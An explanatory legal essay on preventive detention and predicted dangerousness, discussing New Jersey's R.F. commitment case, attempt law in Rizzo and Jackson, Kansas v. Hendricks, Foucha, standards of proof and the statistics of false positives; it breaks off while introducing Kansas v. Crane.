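# Judging people by predicted dangerousness in law

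## Where the law acts on a prediction, and the terms used to judge one

Predicted dangerousness, in law, is an estimate that a person will seriously harm others within some period if left free. Officials in most legal systems act on such estimates. Judges jail people before trial or commit them to secure hospitals, and parole boards keep people in prison, partly or wholly on this basis. Lawyers call confinement preventive detention when it aims to stop future harm rather than punish a past act. It is hard to reconcile with the usual understanding of criminal law, in which people answer for what they have already done, and courts and philosophers disagree about when it is justified.

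Judging people by predicted dangerousness is common in law. In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), a prisoner sentenced to death objected to a Texas law that made the jury predict his behaviour. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection, partly because people throughout American criminal justice commonly have to make such predictions.

### One defendant, from bail to commitment

In 2004 a seventeen-year-old in New Jersey, whom the courts call R.F., committed sexual offences against two children. He pleaded guilty in adult court to endangering their welfare and was sentenced to five years in a state treatment prison for sex offenders. The New Jersey Supreme Court set out these facts in *In the matter of the Civil Commitment of R.F.* (2014). A defendant in that state can be judged on a prediction of his future conduct at four points, and R.F.'s case concerned the last.

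The law first acts on a prediction at bail, and New Jersey rewrote its bail law ten years after R.F.'s offences. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning court administration* (2014), an adult arrested on a warrant for the crime R.F. admitted, endangering a child's welfare, would now wait in jail for up to 48 hours while pretrial staff prepared a risk assessment. As the New Jersey Supreme Court has described it, the assessment rates the risk that the defendant will miss court and the risk of new criminal activity, and includes a recommendation for or against release. Any conditions the judge attaches to release, such as a curfew, must be the least restrictive that will be effective. A prosecutor may also ask for detention until trial for this crime, and the judge may order it on finding clear and convincing evidence that no combination of bail and conditions would be enough.

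At sentencing, the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2024) require the judge to consider both the "risk that the defendant will commit another offense" and the gravity of the harm done. The judge needs credible evidence of that risk. The New Jersey Supreme Court threw out one sentence because the trial judge had apparently assumed, without such evidence, that the defendant had pursued minors online before. R.F.'s judge had an evaluation that classed R.F. as a repetitive and compulsive offender, and imposed parole supervision for life on top of the prison term.

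Parole boards also act on predictions. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' section on *Release of inmate* (2023), the board must release a prisoner at his parole date unless the evidence shows that he has failed to cooperate in his own rehabilitation or that there is a "reasonable expectation" he will violate the conditions of parole. The test used to be narrower. Until 1997, according to the State of New Jersey, the board had to find a "substantial likelihood" of a new crime, and the state's highest court was still deciding a case on that older wording in 2022, in *Sundiata Acoli v. New Jersey State Parole Board*. The change matters because a parolee can break a condition without hurting anyone. R.F.'s lifetime conditions, for example, include living at an approved address and getting permission to leave the state.

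In May 2008, before R.F. had finished his sentence, the State petitioned to commit him under its sexually violent predator (SVP) law. Such laws let a state confine a sex offender, often indefinitely, after the prison sentence ends. Two experts testified for the State. One put him in a group with a 36% likelihood of sexual reoffending within fifteen years, and the other rated his risk moderate to high. R.F.'s expert called it "fairly low". Judge Serena Perretti accepted that he might well "get in trouble" if released, but she refused the petition because she did not find clear and convincing evidence that he was highly likely to commit a sexually violent offence.

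R.F. stayed locked up despite her decision. An appeals panel reversed it, and by the time the New Jersey Supreme Court reinstated it in March 2014, he had spent over five years in the unit for committed offenders, longer than the sentence for his crimes. The court still delayed his release for thirty days so that the State could file a new petition if circumstances had changed. One justice dissented, convinced that the State had proved its case.

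### What each kind of law requires

Pretrial detention confines a person whom the state has accused but not convicted. It requires a criminal charge but not a mental disorder. In federal cases, the U.S. Code's chapter *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) allows a court to detain a defendant as dangerous only after a hearing, with a right to a lawyer and to cross-examine witnesses. According to the National Center for State Courts, American judges had no authority to detain defendants for public safety before a 1970 statute for the District of Columbia, and Congress gave federal courts similar authority in 1984. Judges in the District initially detained about 16% of the people arrested and charged there in fiscal years 2013 and 2014, and released over half of those before their cases ended.

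Civil commitment is court-ordered confinement outside the criminal law, usually on grounds of mental disorder and danger, and it does not require a crime. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Findings, declarations relative to sexually violent predators* (2023) describes the state's ordinary procedure as covering people who are mentally ill and dangerous to themselves, to others or to property. Sexually violent predator (SVP) laws are a hybrid because they require both a past sexual offence and a disorder, though the "mental abnormality" in these statutes can be much less severe than what a hospital would treat as serious mental illness.

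An indeterminate sentence has no fixed end date, and an extended sentence adds time beyond what the offence alone would warrant. Both require a conviction but not a mental disorder. New Zealand judges, for instance, can impose an indeterminate sentence on an adult convicted of certain sexual or violent crimes if they think the person is likely to commit another.

Inchoate offences, such as attempt, conspiracy and some kinds of preparation, are crimes that are complete before any harm occurs. They let police step in early, but only against someone who has already done something, normally with a criminal purpose. The person does not need to have a mental disorder.

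Some powers require neither a past act nor a disorder. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that its precedents allow the executive to detain enemy aliens in wartime without review by a judge.

### Punishing an act and preventing one

Punishment is for a past act. The state has to prove that the person committed it, and desert, meaning the punishment a person merits for a past wrong, is supposed to cap the penalty. Once he has served his sentence he goes free, even if the warden is sure he will reoffend. Preventive detention is based on the danger a person is expected to pose, so he should be released when that danger ends, which could be next week or never.

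For this reason, courts attach different safeguards to punishment and preventive detention. The state must prove a criminal defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and his sentence has limits. A person can be placed in preventive detention on less demanding proof, but in return he is supposed to get treatment if he is ill, periodic review, and release when the reason for holding him no longer applies. The U.S. Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) to defend commitment without a fixed term. It held that the open-ended length did not make the confinement punishment, because the purpose was to hold a man only until his abnormality no longer made him a threat.

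Much therefore depends on whether a judge classifies a law as punishment. American judges start with what the legislators intended. If the legislators did not expressly intend to punish, the judges ask whether the restriction rationally serves some other purpose and whether it is excessive for that purpose. Detention can pass this test. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1987 that detaining a person does not by itself mean that the government has punished him.

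People who are confined can find it hard to tell prevention from punishment. Judge Perretti observed that the prosecutor had accepted a plea that exposed R.F. to at most five years on the endangering charges, and that the State now wanted a commitment that was "tantamount to life in custody". She was worried about proportion, which is a limit on punishment. Prevention has no obvious equivalent, because a person whose past offence was small can still pose a large future risk.

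### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a psychologist scores 100 defendants and flags some as dangerous. The judge then releases all 100, so that everyone can later see which of them did serious harm.

| | Went on to do serious harm | Did no such harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that does the harm, here 20 in 100. False positives are the 24 people the psychologist flagged who hurt nobody. False negatives are the 4 people she passed as safe who did the harm.

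Sensitivity is the share of the harmful people that the test flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of the harmless people that it flags, here 24 out of 80, or 30%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do the harm, here 16 out of 40, or 40%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged people who are harmless. In the table, the first is 30% and the second is 60%. Both are calculated from the 24 harmless people who were flagged, but the false positive rate divides them by everyone who is harmless (80), while the second figure divides them by everyone flagged (40). A judge deciding whether to lock up a flagged man needs the second figure. Some writers use "false positive rate" for both, so readers need to check what the author divided by. The gap between the two is much wider when the harm is rare.

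The 36% in R.F.'s case is a type of PPV. If it was right, about 36 of every 100 men in his risk group would sexually reoffend within fifteen years, and a state that committed all 100 would be holding about 64 who would not. R.F.'s expert argued that the scoring tool was unsuitable for him because he had cognitive limitations and had offended as a juvenile.

The table is also hard to fill in in practice, because judges do not release everyone. If a judge frees a man who then attacks somebody, the mistake is public, but nobody, including the judge, finds out if a man who was confined would have lived quietly.

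### How sure a court must be

A standard of proof sets how sure a court must be before it acts and who bears the risk of a mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the three common standards in these terms in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Preponderance of the evidence, the rule for ordinary disputes over money, means more likely than not, and the two sides share the risk of error about equally. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the rule for criminal convictions, where society takes on nearly all the risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two. New Jersey's judges describe it as evidence that produces "a firm belief or conviction" that the allegation is true.

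Frank Addington's mother petitioned to have him committed indefinitely to a Texas mental hospital. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The justices held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, because a mistaken commitment harms the individual much more than it harms the state. But they declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. That standard works for "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused did the act, and they doubted that a state could ever meet it in proving that a person was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

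One can also read that last point as a reason to commit fewer people. *Clear but Unconvincing* (2021), an article revisiting the case, notes that some courts apply the reasonable-doubt standard to civil commitment because of the stigma or the loss of liberty. The justices also relied on doctors and family to watch over patients and get mistaken commitments corrected. R.F. spent his five years in the unit without any judge reviewing his mental state, although his case was unusual because it was held up in appeals.

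No one knows how much the wording changes decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that it had no direct studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and suspected that the middle one was the least understood. Which side has to meet the standard also matters. Under the U.S. Code (2009), detention is the default for a defendant who has been found guilty of certain serious federal crimes and is awaiting sentencing. To release him, the judge needs clear and convincing evidence that he is not likely to flee or pose a danger, and other conditions also apply.

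Predictions complicate proof further because the thing to be proved is itself a probability. New Jersey had to produce clear and convincing evidence that R.F. was highly likely to reoffend. "Clear and convincing" describes how confident the judge must be, while "highly likely" describes the risk. A judge could be certain that a man's risk was 36% and still not know whether 36% counts as "highly likely". The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023) give no percentage. They define "likely" as a propensity great enough "to pose a threat to the health and safety of others", and the state's judges have read the word as "highly likely" to keep the law constitutional.

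### Four positions

There are four competing positions on when, if ever, the state may confine someone based on a prediction. The first is that only a wrongful act can justify coercion, so the state may intervene early only by criminalizing acts such as attempts and conspiracies. The second is that the state may confine dangerous people who cannot control themselves, which is the usual justification for civil commitment. The third is that the state may confine anyone if doing so prevents more harm than it causes, and pretrial detention comes closest to applying this principle. The fourth is that someone who has committed a serious crime has given up part of his protection against confinement for future risk, so a judge may hold him longer than the crime alone would warrant.

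Their defenders disagree about how well anyone can predict violence, how low rates of violence affect the predictions, how likely a crime must be before detention is justified, and whether statistics about a group may be used to decide one person's case.

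## The view that only a wrongful act can justify coercion

If only a wrongful act can justify coercion, New Jersey should have released R.F. when his sentence ended. Some of the men released under such a rule would reoffend, more than a third of them if the estimate for his risk group was right. Defenders of the rule, usually called the act requirement, accept this consequence, but most make an exception for people who cannot control themselves.

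### The freedom to decide otherwise

The philosopher Antony Duff argues that responsible people should be free to determine their own conduct, including whether they obey the criminal law. In *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, he describes that law as one that citizens impose on themselves, and he wants trials and punishments to treat people with the respect due to a citizen. Such a law gives people reasons not to offend and leaves the decision to them. Someone detained because he is predicted to offend can't make that decision. He might have backed out at the last minute, but he has no way to show this while detained.

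Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner take a less absolute view in *Preventive Justice*. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, and ask how it can do so while still treating everyone as a responsible moral agent. The law professor Michael Corrado describes a stricter principle, which he thinks was central to American criminal justice until recently. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* summarises it as allowing the state to control crime by responsible people only through punishment and the threat of it, "regardless of how dangerous they may be".

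This view can be held even if the forecasts are accurate. In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, Christopher Slobogin lists unreliable prediction and the dehumanisation of the person confined as separate objections to preventive detention. Better tools would help only with the first. Still, the argument from freedom becomes harder to defend as forecasts improve, because leaving a person free to decide whether to offend puts potential victims at risk, and they have plans for their lives too.

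Quarantine looks like a counterexample. A person with a dangerous infection is usually capable of responsible choice and has usually done nothing wrong, yet few people object to isolating him. Defenders of the act requirement can answer that he spreads the disease without deciding to, so isolating him does not pre-empt a decision to hurt anyone. That answer seems right for someone who can't avoid infecting others, but it works less well for someone who could choose to stay at home.

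Another common argument appeals to the presumption of innocence. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* objects that punishing people in advance treats them as guilty before they have done anything. A state can avoid this objection by confining a person without blaming him, as civil commitment is supposed to do, but this doesn't answer Duff's argument, because the person still loses the decision whether to offend.

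### Punishing a condition

American constitutional law has a version of the act requirement, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robinson v. California* (1962). A Los Angeles police officer examined Lawrence Robinson's arms and saw scar tissue and what looked like needle marks. Robinson was doing nothing illegal at the time. Two officers testified that he had admitted using narcotics. He denied it in court and blamed the marks on an allergic condition from his military service.

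California made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least ninety days in jail. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Robinson of being an addict even if they did not believe he had used drugs in Los Angeles. He also told them that addiction was a continuing offence, so the police could arrest an addict "at any time before he reforms".

The justices reversed the conviction because they considered the punishment cruel and unusual. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, treated addiction as an illness and said that even one day in prison would be too much for having a common cold. Justice John Marshall Harlan's reasoning was closer to Duff's. He was willing to let a state decide that addiction was not an illness. But he thought that addiction by itself was only a strong propensity to use drugs, and that the trial judge had therefore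 let the jury punish "a bare desire to commit a criminal act".

*Robinson* supports the act requirement less than it first appears to, because it limits punishment but not other kinds of confinement. Stewart wrote that a state could force addicts into treatment and hold them there for a time. Justice William Douglas, who agreed with him, thought a state could confine an addict "for the protection of society". Justice Tom Clark dissented, partly because he saw little difference between criminal and civil confinement. California already had a civil programme that held addicts for between three months and two years if they had lost their self-control. A state can therefore commit someone for a condition it may not punish, possibly for longer than a jail term.

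### How close a robber has to get

Anyone who thinks coercion requires a wrongful act has to say which acts count. Nobody thinks the police must wait until a gunman fires. The criminal law addresses this with inchoate offences, such as attempt, but American courts disagreed throughout the twentieth century about when preparation becomes an attempt.

On January 14, 1927, Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed with pistols, drove around the Bronx looking for Charles Rao, whom they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. Rizzo's job was to point Rao out. They went to the bank and several building sites but did not find him. Police followed them to a site on 180th Street and arrested all four, and a jury convicted them of attempted robbery.

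In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery, although the judges had no doubt that he meant to commit the robbery. They applied what lawyers call the dangerous proximity test, under which an act is an attempt only if it comes so near to the crime that "in all reasonable probability" the crime would have followed "but for timely interference". Rizzo had not found Rao, the intended victim, so he could not yet rob him. The judges reasoned that a man who arms himself and sets out to kill someone he cannot find is likewise not guilty of attempted murder.

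The other three men had not appealed. Their convictions stood, and the judges could only suggest that the district attorney take their cases to the governor.

Weisberg's *The Story of Rizzo* (2015) examines the trial record, which makes the robbery look closer to happening than the opinion does. Rizzo had gone into the bank and asked a clerk whether Rao had collected the payroll yet, and Rao arrived at 180th Street just after the arrests. If the police had waited a little longer, the same men with the same plan and guns might well have been guilty.

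Weisberg thinks judges conflate several concerns when they draw this line: how near the threat has come, how likely the crime was if nobody had intervened, and how much the person's actions confirm other evidence of his intent. Only the likelihood of the crime is a prediction. A defender of the act requirement can accept a test that uses actions to prove intent, but should be less comfortable with one that makes guilt depend on what would probably have happened next, as the wording in *Rizzo* does.

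Waiting until a crime is nearly complete to count it as an attempt also puts the public at risk, because the police may hold off too long in order to get a conviction. But they can often break up a plan without convicting anyone. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police officers have been able to stop a person briefly if they reasonably suspect that he is about to commit a crime, and to search him for weapons if they reasonably fear he is armed. This power supports the case for a strict attempt test, but it is an exception to the requirement of a wrongful act, because even a brief stop is coercion based on a prediction.

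### A substantial step

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state legislatures, treats conduct as an attempt at an earlier stage. Under section 5.01, a person who intends a crime is guilty of attempting it once he takes a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in that crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative" of his criminal purpose. The section lists steps that can be enough, such as searching for the intended victim, scouting the planned scene of the crime, or carrying equipment there that has no lawful use in the circumstances.

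The drafters said judges should look at what the person had already done, rather than at what he still had to do, as the proximity tests had required. They expected this to make more people criminally liable. They also wanted the police to be able to arrest dangerous people sooner without preventing their conviction.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Jackson* (1977) shows the difference this makes. Vanessa Hodges recruited Martin Allen to help her rob a Brooklyn bank, and Robert Jackson drove them there on June 14, 1976. They arrived too late to slip in with the manager, decided they needed another man, picked up William Scott in Coney Island, and went back. Allen and Scott each went inside to look around. Scott reported that there were customers inside, and Hodges suggested trying again the following Monday.

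The police arrested Hodges that Friday for a different bank robbery, and she told the FBI everything. On Sunday Allen told her on the phone that he was calling off the planned robbery because he had heard about her arrest. But on Monday he, Jackson and Scott drove around the bank for a while, noticed the agents watching them, and sped off. The agents caught them and found two sawn-off shotguns, masks and handcuffs in the car.

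| | *Rizzo*, January 14, 1927 | *Jackson*, June 14, 1976 | *Jackson*, June 21, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A payroll carrier they could not find | A bank | The same bank |
| Weapons | Two loaded revolvers | Sawn-off shotguns | Two sawn-off shotguns, one of which did not work |
| Closest they came | A building site where the victim had not yet arrived | Two of them inside the bank, looking around | One of them outside the bank, drinking coffee |
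| Why it ended | The police arrested them | They decided to wait a week | They spotted the FBI, which then arrested them |
| Test | Dangerous proximity | Substantial step | Substantial step |
| Attempted robbery? | No | Yes | Yes |

The trial judge called the attempt question "a close one", but he convicted the three men for both days and the appeal judges agreed. Allen got ten years on each attempt count, to run at the same time.

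Rizzo would probably have lost under the Code. He and his friends were armed and searching for their victim, which is on the Code's list, and Weisberg thinks a modern prosecutor might have proved an attempt.

It is less clear that Jackson would have won under the older test. His group had no trouble finding their target, since it was a bank. The trial judge also found that on June 21 they would have gone ahead if they had not noticed the FBI, which is close to what the *Rizzo* judges required. The conviction for June 14 depends most on the Code. That day the group looked at the customers, drove back to Coney Island and bought stockings and gloves for the next try. Nobody interfered, so it is hard to say that a robbery would have happened "but for timely interference."

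The Code gives a defence to someone who takes a substantial step but then gives up the plan completely and voluntarily. Postponing the crime until a better moment does not count, so the defence did not apply to June 14. The defence fits Duff's idea that a person can still decide otherwise, but it only helps someone who does so before the police arrive. A man arrested after his first substantial step may have been about to go home, and the Code does not require courts to decide whether he would have.

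### Why the Code grades attempts like completed crimes

Under section 5.05 of the Model Penal Code, an attempt is generally as serious an offence as the completed crime, except for the gravest felonies, where it ranks one step lower. The drafters based this rule on the offender's dangerousness. The textbook chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes their view that "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition". They wanted the law to reach "persons who have manifested a propensity to engage in dangerous criminal activity". A burglar who finds the door locked has shown the same disposition as one who finds it open, and on this view the state has as much reason to restrain him.

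Equal punishment can be defended without mentioning danger. Ashworth argued in *Criminal Attempts and the Role of Resulting Harm* (1988) that a person who fails through bad luck or misjudgment is no less culpable than one who succeeds. That argument is persuasive for someone who shoots at a person and misses, but less so for Rizzo, who still had most of the robbery ahead of him. Ashworth himself wanted sentences to distinguish complete attempts from incomplete ones, whereas the Code grades both the same.

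Most American legislatures punish attempts less severely than completed crimes. According to Weisberg, an attempt often carries about half the sentence for the completed crime, or is classed one grade lower. New York lowers most attempted felonies by one grade, as the statute reproduced in Open Casebook's *Attempt* shows.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #13* (2017) shows that the District of Columbia had no consistent rule for how severely to punish attempts compared with completed crimes. The maximum sentence was three years for attempted robbery and fifteen for robbery. For murder it was life, while for attempted murder it was five years under the general attempt law, or fifteen if the attempt got as far as an assault. Attempted drug crimes had the same maximum as completed ones. The commission proposed that the default maximum for an attempt be half the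 maximum for the completed crime.

These discounts are hard to explain if the point of punishing attempts is to contain dangerous people, because failing does not make a would-be murderer safe. They make more sense if legislators think punishment should depend partly on the harm a person has done.

### Agreements, weapons and preparation

Prosecutors can often avoid the argument about attempts by charging conspiracy, which is a crime of agreement. Jackson and his co-defendants conceded that the evidence proved a conspiracy but denied that they had attempted a robbery. The evidence against Rizzo would also have proved a conspiracy, according to Weisberg, but in New York it was only a misdemeanour, which may be why the prosecutor didn't charge it.

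Possession offences allow conviction at an even earlier stage, because the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone planned a robbery. The *Rizzo* judges pointed out that two of the men could be convicted of carrying pistols illegally. In *Jackson* all three defendants were guilty of possessing unregistered shotguns, including Scott, who argued that there was no evidence he had even touched them. The appeal judges held that he had at least helped the others to possess them.

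Britain went furthest in its terrorism law. Lowe's *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006* recounts that the government drafted the Act after the attacks on London in July 2005. Section 5, *Preparation of terrorist acts* (2006), covers anyone who intends to commit terrorism, or to help someone else commit it, and "engages in any conduct in preparation" for doing so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

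The official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* (2006) explain why the existing offences were not enough. An attempt had to be "more than merely preparatory", a conspiracy needed an agreement, and both had to concern a specific offence. Section 5 removes all three limits, so it can apply to a man acting alone with no particular target or date in mind. The notes give the example of someone who has the necessary intention and possesses items he could use for terrorism, even if not immediately.

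If Parliament had written the same rule for robbery, Rizzo's group would have been guilty that morning, when one of them switched the number plates on their stolen car.

A judge sentencing someone under section 5 may have to make a second prediction, about what the offender might do later. The Sentencing Council's *Preparation of Terrorist Acts*, a draft guideline from 2018, lists the offence among those that can bring an extended sentence. The conviction lets the state step in long before any attack, and the extended sentence can then add time based on that second prediction.

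### Whether these offences already punish a prediction

Nobody lost any money in *Rizzo* or *Jackson*. A critic can say that if the state can imprison Allen for ten years over a robbery that never took place, then criminal law already confines people for expected harm. Standard explanations of attempt law also rely partly on expected harm. The textbook chapter *§ 27.04 Punishing Attempts* gives several reasons for punishing attempts, including that people who try to commit crimes are likely to remain dangerous and that the police need legal authority to stop a crime before it is complete. On this account, Allen and R.F. differ only in the quality of the evidence, because a shotgun outside a bank is a better predictor than a risk assessment score.

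Defenders of the act requirement reply that Allen had already done wrong. He decided to rob people, armed himself and went to where they worked, though he had the chance to decide otherwise. The people in the bank had a complaint against him even if they never found out, just as a person has a complaint against someone who shoots at her from behind and misses.

Allen would still have deserved his punishment if a stroke had left him unable to rob anyone, but the State would have had no reason to keep holding R.F. after such a stroke.

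The reply works well for *Jackson*. It is weaker for acts further from the harm, partly because the person has more decisions left to make. Allen had few left when he was outside the bank with a shotgun, but someone who has bought a map or a bag of fertiliser may still drop the idea at many points. Duff's argument for leaving people free to decide applies to that person almost as strongly as to someone who has only thought about the crime.

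Early acts are also weaker evidence of intent. Someone waiting outside a bank with masks, handcuffs and a shotgun is probably planning to rob it, but someone who buys a bag of fertiliser may want it for a garden rather than a bomb. When the act is ambiguous, the prosecutor has to rely on other evidence of intent, often the suspect's own words. Rizzo confessed at a police station after an officer hit him with a blackjack hard enough to make him bleed, and he later said he was too dazed to remember it. Weisberg suggests that strict attempt tests may have had an overlooked benefit, because they made convictions depend less on evidence that the police got by questionable means.

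The intention can be vague too. Allen meant to rob a particular bank on a particular morning, but under section 5 intending "acts of terrorism generally" is enough. A person with no target, date or method in mind has decided much less than Allen had, so there is less of a formed intention for the state to punish.

Buying fertiliser to make a bomb is wrong, but it is hard to see how the purchase alone could deserve life in prison. Most of the justification for such a sentence has to come from the deaths the buyer was expected to cause.

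The reply does not cover possession offences when the prosecutor need not prove any plan to hurt someone. A defender of the view can treat these bans as safety rules, like speed limits, and say that breaking a fair rule is wrong in itself. That may justify a modest penalty. But legislators ban sawn-off shotguns, for example, because they predict what people in general will do with them, and justifying a long sentence would again require a prediction about the person holding one.

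A strict defender of this view could refuse to punish anyone who has not taken the last step towards the crime, but would then have to acquit Jackson, Scott and Allen of attempted robbery. A more moderate defender could keep the early offences but cap their sentences at what the preparation itself deserves. Anyone who wants to keep life imprisonment for the earliest preparation has to admit that the sentence is based largely on prediction.

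## The view that people who cannot control themselves may be confined

The argument for leaving people free until they offend depends on their ability to choose not to. Some people may lack that ability. A man with severe psychosis may believe that his neighbour is poisoning him and that he has to strike first, and the threat of prison is unlikely to deter him. Many lawyers and philosophers think the state may confine someone like this because he is dangerous, even before he commits a crime, but must leave people who are responsible for their actions free until they offend.

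In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy* (2011), Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes American law in roughly these terms and calls it "desert/disease jurisprudence". The state can lock up a responsible person because he deserves it, or a dangerous person whose disorder makes him not responsible. According to Law & Liberty, Corrado similarly has one rule for punishment and a separate, non-punitive rule for preventive detention and treatment.

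Both cases depend on whether the person can respond to reasons. Duff objected that detaining people in advance takes away their decision whether to offend. If an illness has already taken that decision away from someone, the state overrides less by detaining him. He is also not to blame for being dangerous, so the state owes him treatment and decent conditions.

### Dangerous, sane and at the end of a sentence

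This leaves a gap for a man who is sane, likely to hurt someone, and about to finish his sentence. He deserves no more punishment and has no illness that would justify committing him, so the state has to release him. *Uncontrollable Urges and Irrational People* (Morse, 2002) traces the gap to a basic rule of American society that the state may not confine people for dangerousness alone.

Legislators and judges have often tried to fill this gap, either by lengthening sentences for people they consider dangerous or by stretching the idea of mental disorder to cover more of them. In *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, Morse (2004) argues that some of these efforts are open and others covert, and that pure preventive detention is more common than people usually assume. He doesn't think longer sentences can be reconciled with desert. American courts have mostly argued about stretching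 the idea of mental disorder, and about how much disorder the state has to prove.

### Why danger is not enough

This view best fits people like Frank Addington, whose case set the standard of proof for civil commitment. Texas had committed him to mental hospitals temporarily seven times between 1969 and 1975, and indefinitely three times. He had serious delusions, often threatened his parents, and had escaped from hospital several times. Two psychiatrists diagnosed him with schizophrenia.

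The U.S. Supreme Court chose clear and convincing evidence over proof beyond reasonable doubt as the standard for civil commitment partly because it thought a mistaken release also harms the patient. In its view, someone with an untreated and debilitating illness is not "wholly at liberty" even outside the hospital. *Clear but Unconvincing* rejects this and argues that the lower standard harms patients' health as well as their freedom. Whether or not the Court was right, this reasoning applies only to people who are ill and whom the hospital might help.

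Terry Foucha entered a married couple's home with a revolver, intending to steal, chased them out and fired at the police. In 1984 a Louisiana judge found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric facility. Four years later a hospital panel reported that he had shown no sign of mental illness since he arrived. One doctor thought he had probably had a drug-induced psychosis and had recovered from it.

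But the same doctor said that Foucha had an antisocial personality, which the doctor considered untreatable and did not regard as a mental disease. Foucha had also been in several altercations at the facility, and the doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was safe. Under Louisiana law Foucha had to prove that he was not dangerous, so this was enough for the judge to send him back.

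In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), five U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the state could hold Foucha only while he was both mentally ill and dangerous. Justice Byron White pointed out that many convicts have the same kind of personality disorder, so if it justified holding Foucha indefinitely, it would also justify holding them after their sentences. White also found it strange to release sane convicts who had known exactly what they were doing while keeping a man who had not known right from wrong. If Foucha had assaulted other inmates, the state could have prosecuted him.

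The majority depended on the vote of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who took a narrower view. She thought a state might be able to detain someone like Foucha after he recovered if the type and length of the detention matched a pressing danger, but that it could not keep him as a mental patient without a medical reason.

Louisiana's supreme court later applied the ruling to a man named Edwards, in a case described in *Insanity Acquittees with Resolved Substance-Induced Psychosis*. There was clear and convincing evidence that Edwards was dangerous, but the State could not show that he was mentally ill, because antisocial personality disorder does not count as a mental illness under Louisiana law. He was therefore entitled to a conditional discharge. White's rule requires this outcome, and legislators understandably look for ways around the rule.

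### Leroy Hendricks

In 1994, Kansas passed a sexually violent predator (SVP) law because its legislators believed that a "small but extremely dangerous group" of sex offenders had no mental disease that would qualify them for ordinary commitment. The new law required only a "mental abnormality" or a "personality disorder" that made the person likely to commit predatory acts of sexual violence. The State first used it against Leroy Hendricks, who was about to move to a halfway house after nearly ten years in prison for taking indecent liberties with two thirteen-year-old boys.

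Hendricks had been abusing children since 1955. A state psychiatric hospital discharged him in 1965 as "safe to be at large", and he assaulted two more children soon afterwards. After his parole in 1972 he started a treatment programme, abandoned it, and abused his stepchildren for about four years. He told the jury that when he got "stressed out" he could not "control the urge", and that the only sure way to stop himself was "to die". The jury unanimously found him to be a sexually violent predator.

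The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the law on the ground that a mental abnormality was not a mental illness. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that legislators did not have to use psychiatrists' vocabulary. He thought it was enough that the law required both dangerousness and a condition that made it "difficult, if not impossible" for the person to control his behaviour. Hendricks had admitted that he lacked control, and Thomas thought this distinguished him from other dangerous people whom the state should deal with only through the criminal courts.

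Eight of the nine justices accepted Kansas's definition. The justices split over whether the commitment was punishment. This mattered because Hendricks had committed his crimes before the law existed, and the Constitution forbids a state to increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent concentrated on treatment. Kansas told the justices that Hendricks's condition was treatable. Yet the law did not provide for treatment until his prison term was almost over, and after his commitment the programme's director said that Hendricks was getting "essentially no treatment". The director also admitted that he was not qualified to run the programme. Breyer argued that legislators who wanted to cure Hendricks would have had treatment begin soon after his conviction. He counted seventeen states with laws for committing or treating dangerous sex offenders,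 ten of which began treatment soon after the person was charged. Kansas also had not required anyone to consider a less restrictive option, such as supervision in a halfway house.

Thomas replied that a state may confine dangerous people even when no treatment works, as it may with someone who has an untreatable infectious disease. He excused the slow start to treatment because Hendricks was the first person committed under the law, and cited the State's assurance that people in the programme were by then getting more than thirty hours a week.

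Breyer did not dispute that a state could confine someone who was ill, dangerous and untreatable, but he objected that Kansas said it could treat Hendricks and then hadn't done so. He has the better argument on this point, at least for anyone who bases confinement on a lack of control, because the state should then try to restore that control as early as possible. Kansas instead held Hendricks responsible for his crimes until his sentence was nearly over, and then regarded him as someone who could not help committing them.

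Justice Anthony Kennedy voted with Thomas but warned that states might use commitment to make up for a plea bargain that had turned out too lenient. Judge Perretti had suspected something close to this in R.F.'s case. Kennedy added that the Court's precedents would not support such commitment laws if "mental abnormality" proved too imprecise a category.

### What "serious difficulty" requires

Hendricks's confession had made the question of control easy, but Michael Crane made no such confession. One day in 1993 he exposed himself to an attendant at a tanning salon. Half an hour later he went into a video shop, waited until he was the only customer, exposed himself to the clerk, grabbed her by the neck and threatened to rape her, then ran out.

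Psychologists diagnosed Michael Crane with exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder. One said his behaviour was partly wilful and partly uncontrollable. But the State's experts agreed that his disorder did not leave him unable to control his dangerous behaviour. A jury still found him to be a sexually violent predator, because the judge had not asked it to decide whether he could control himself. The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the commitment, and the State appealed.

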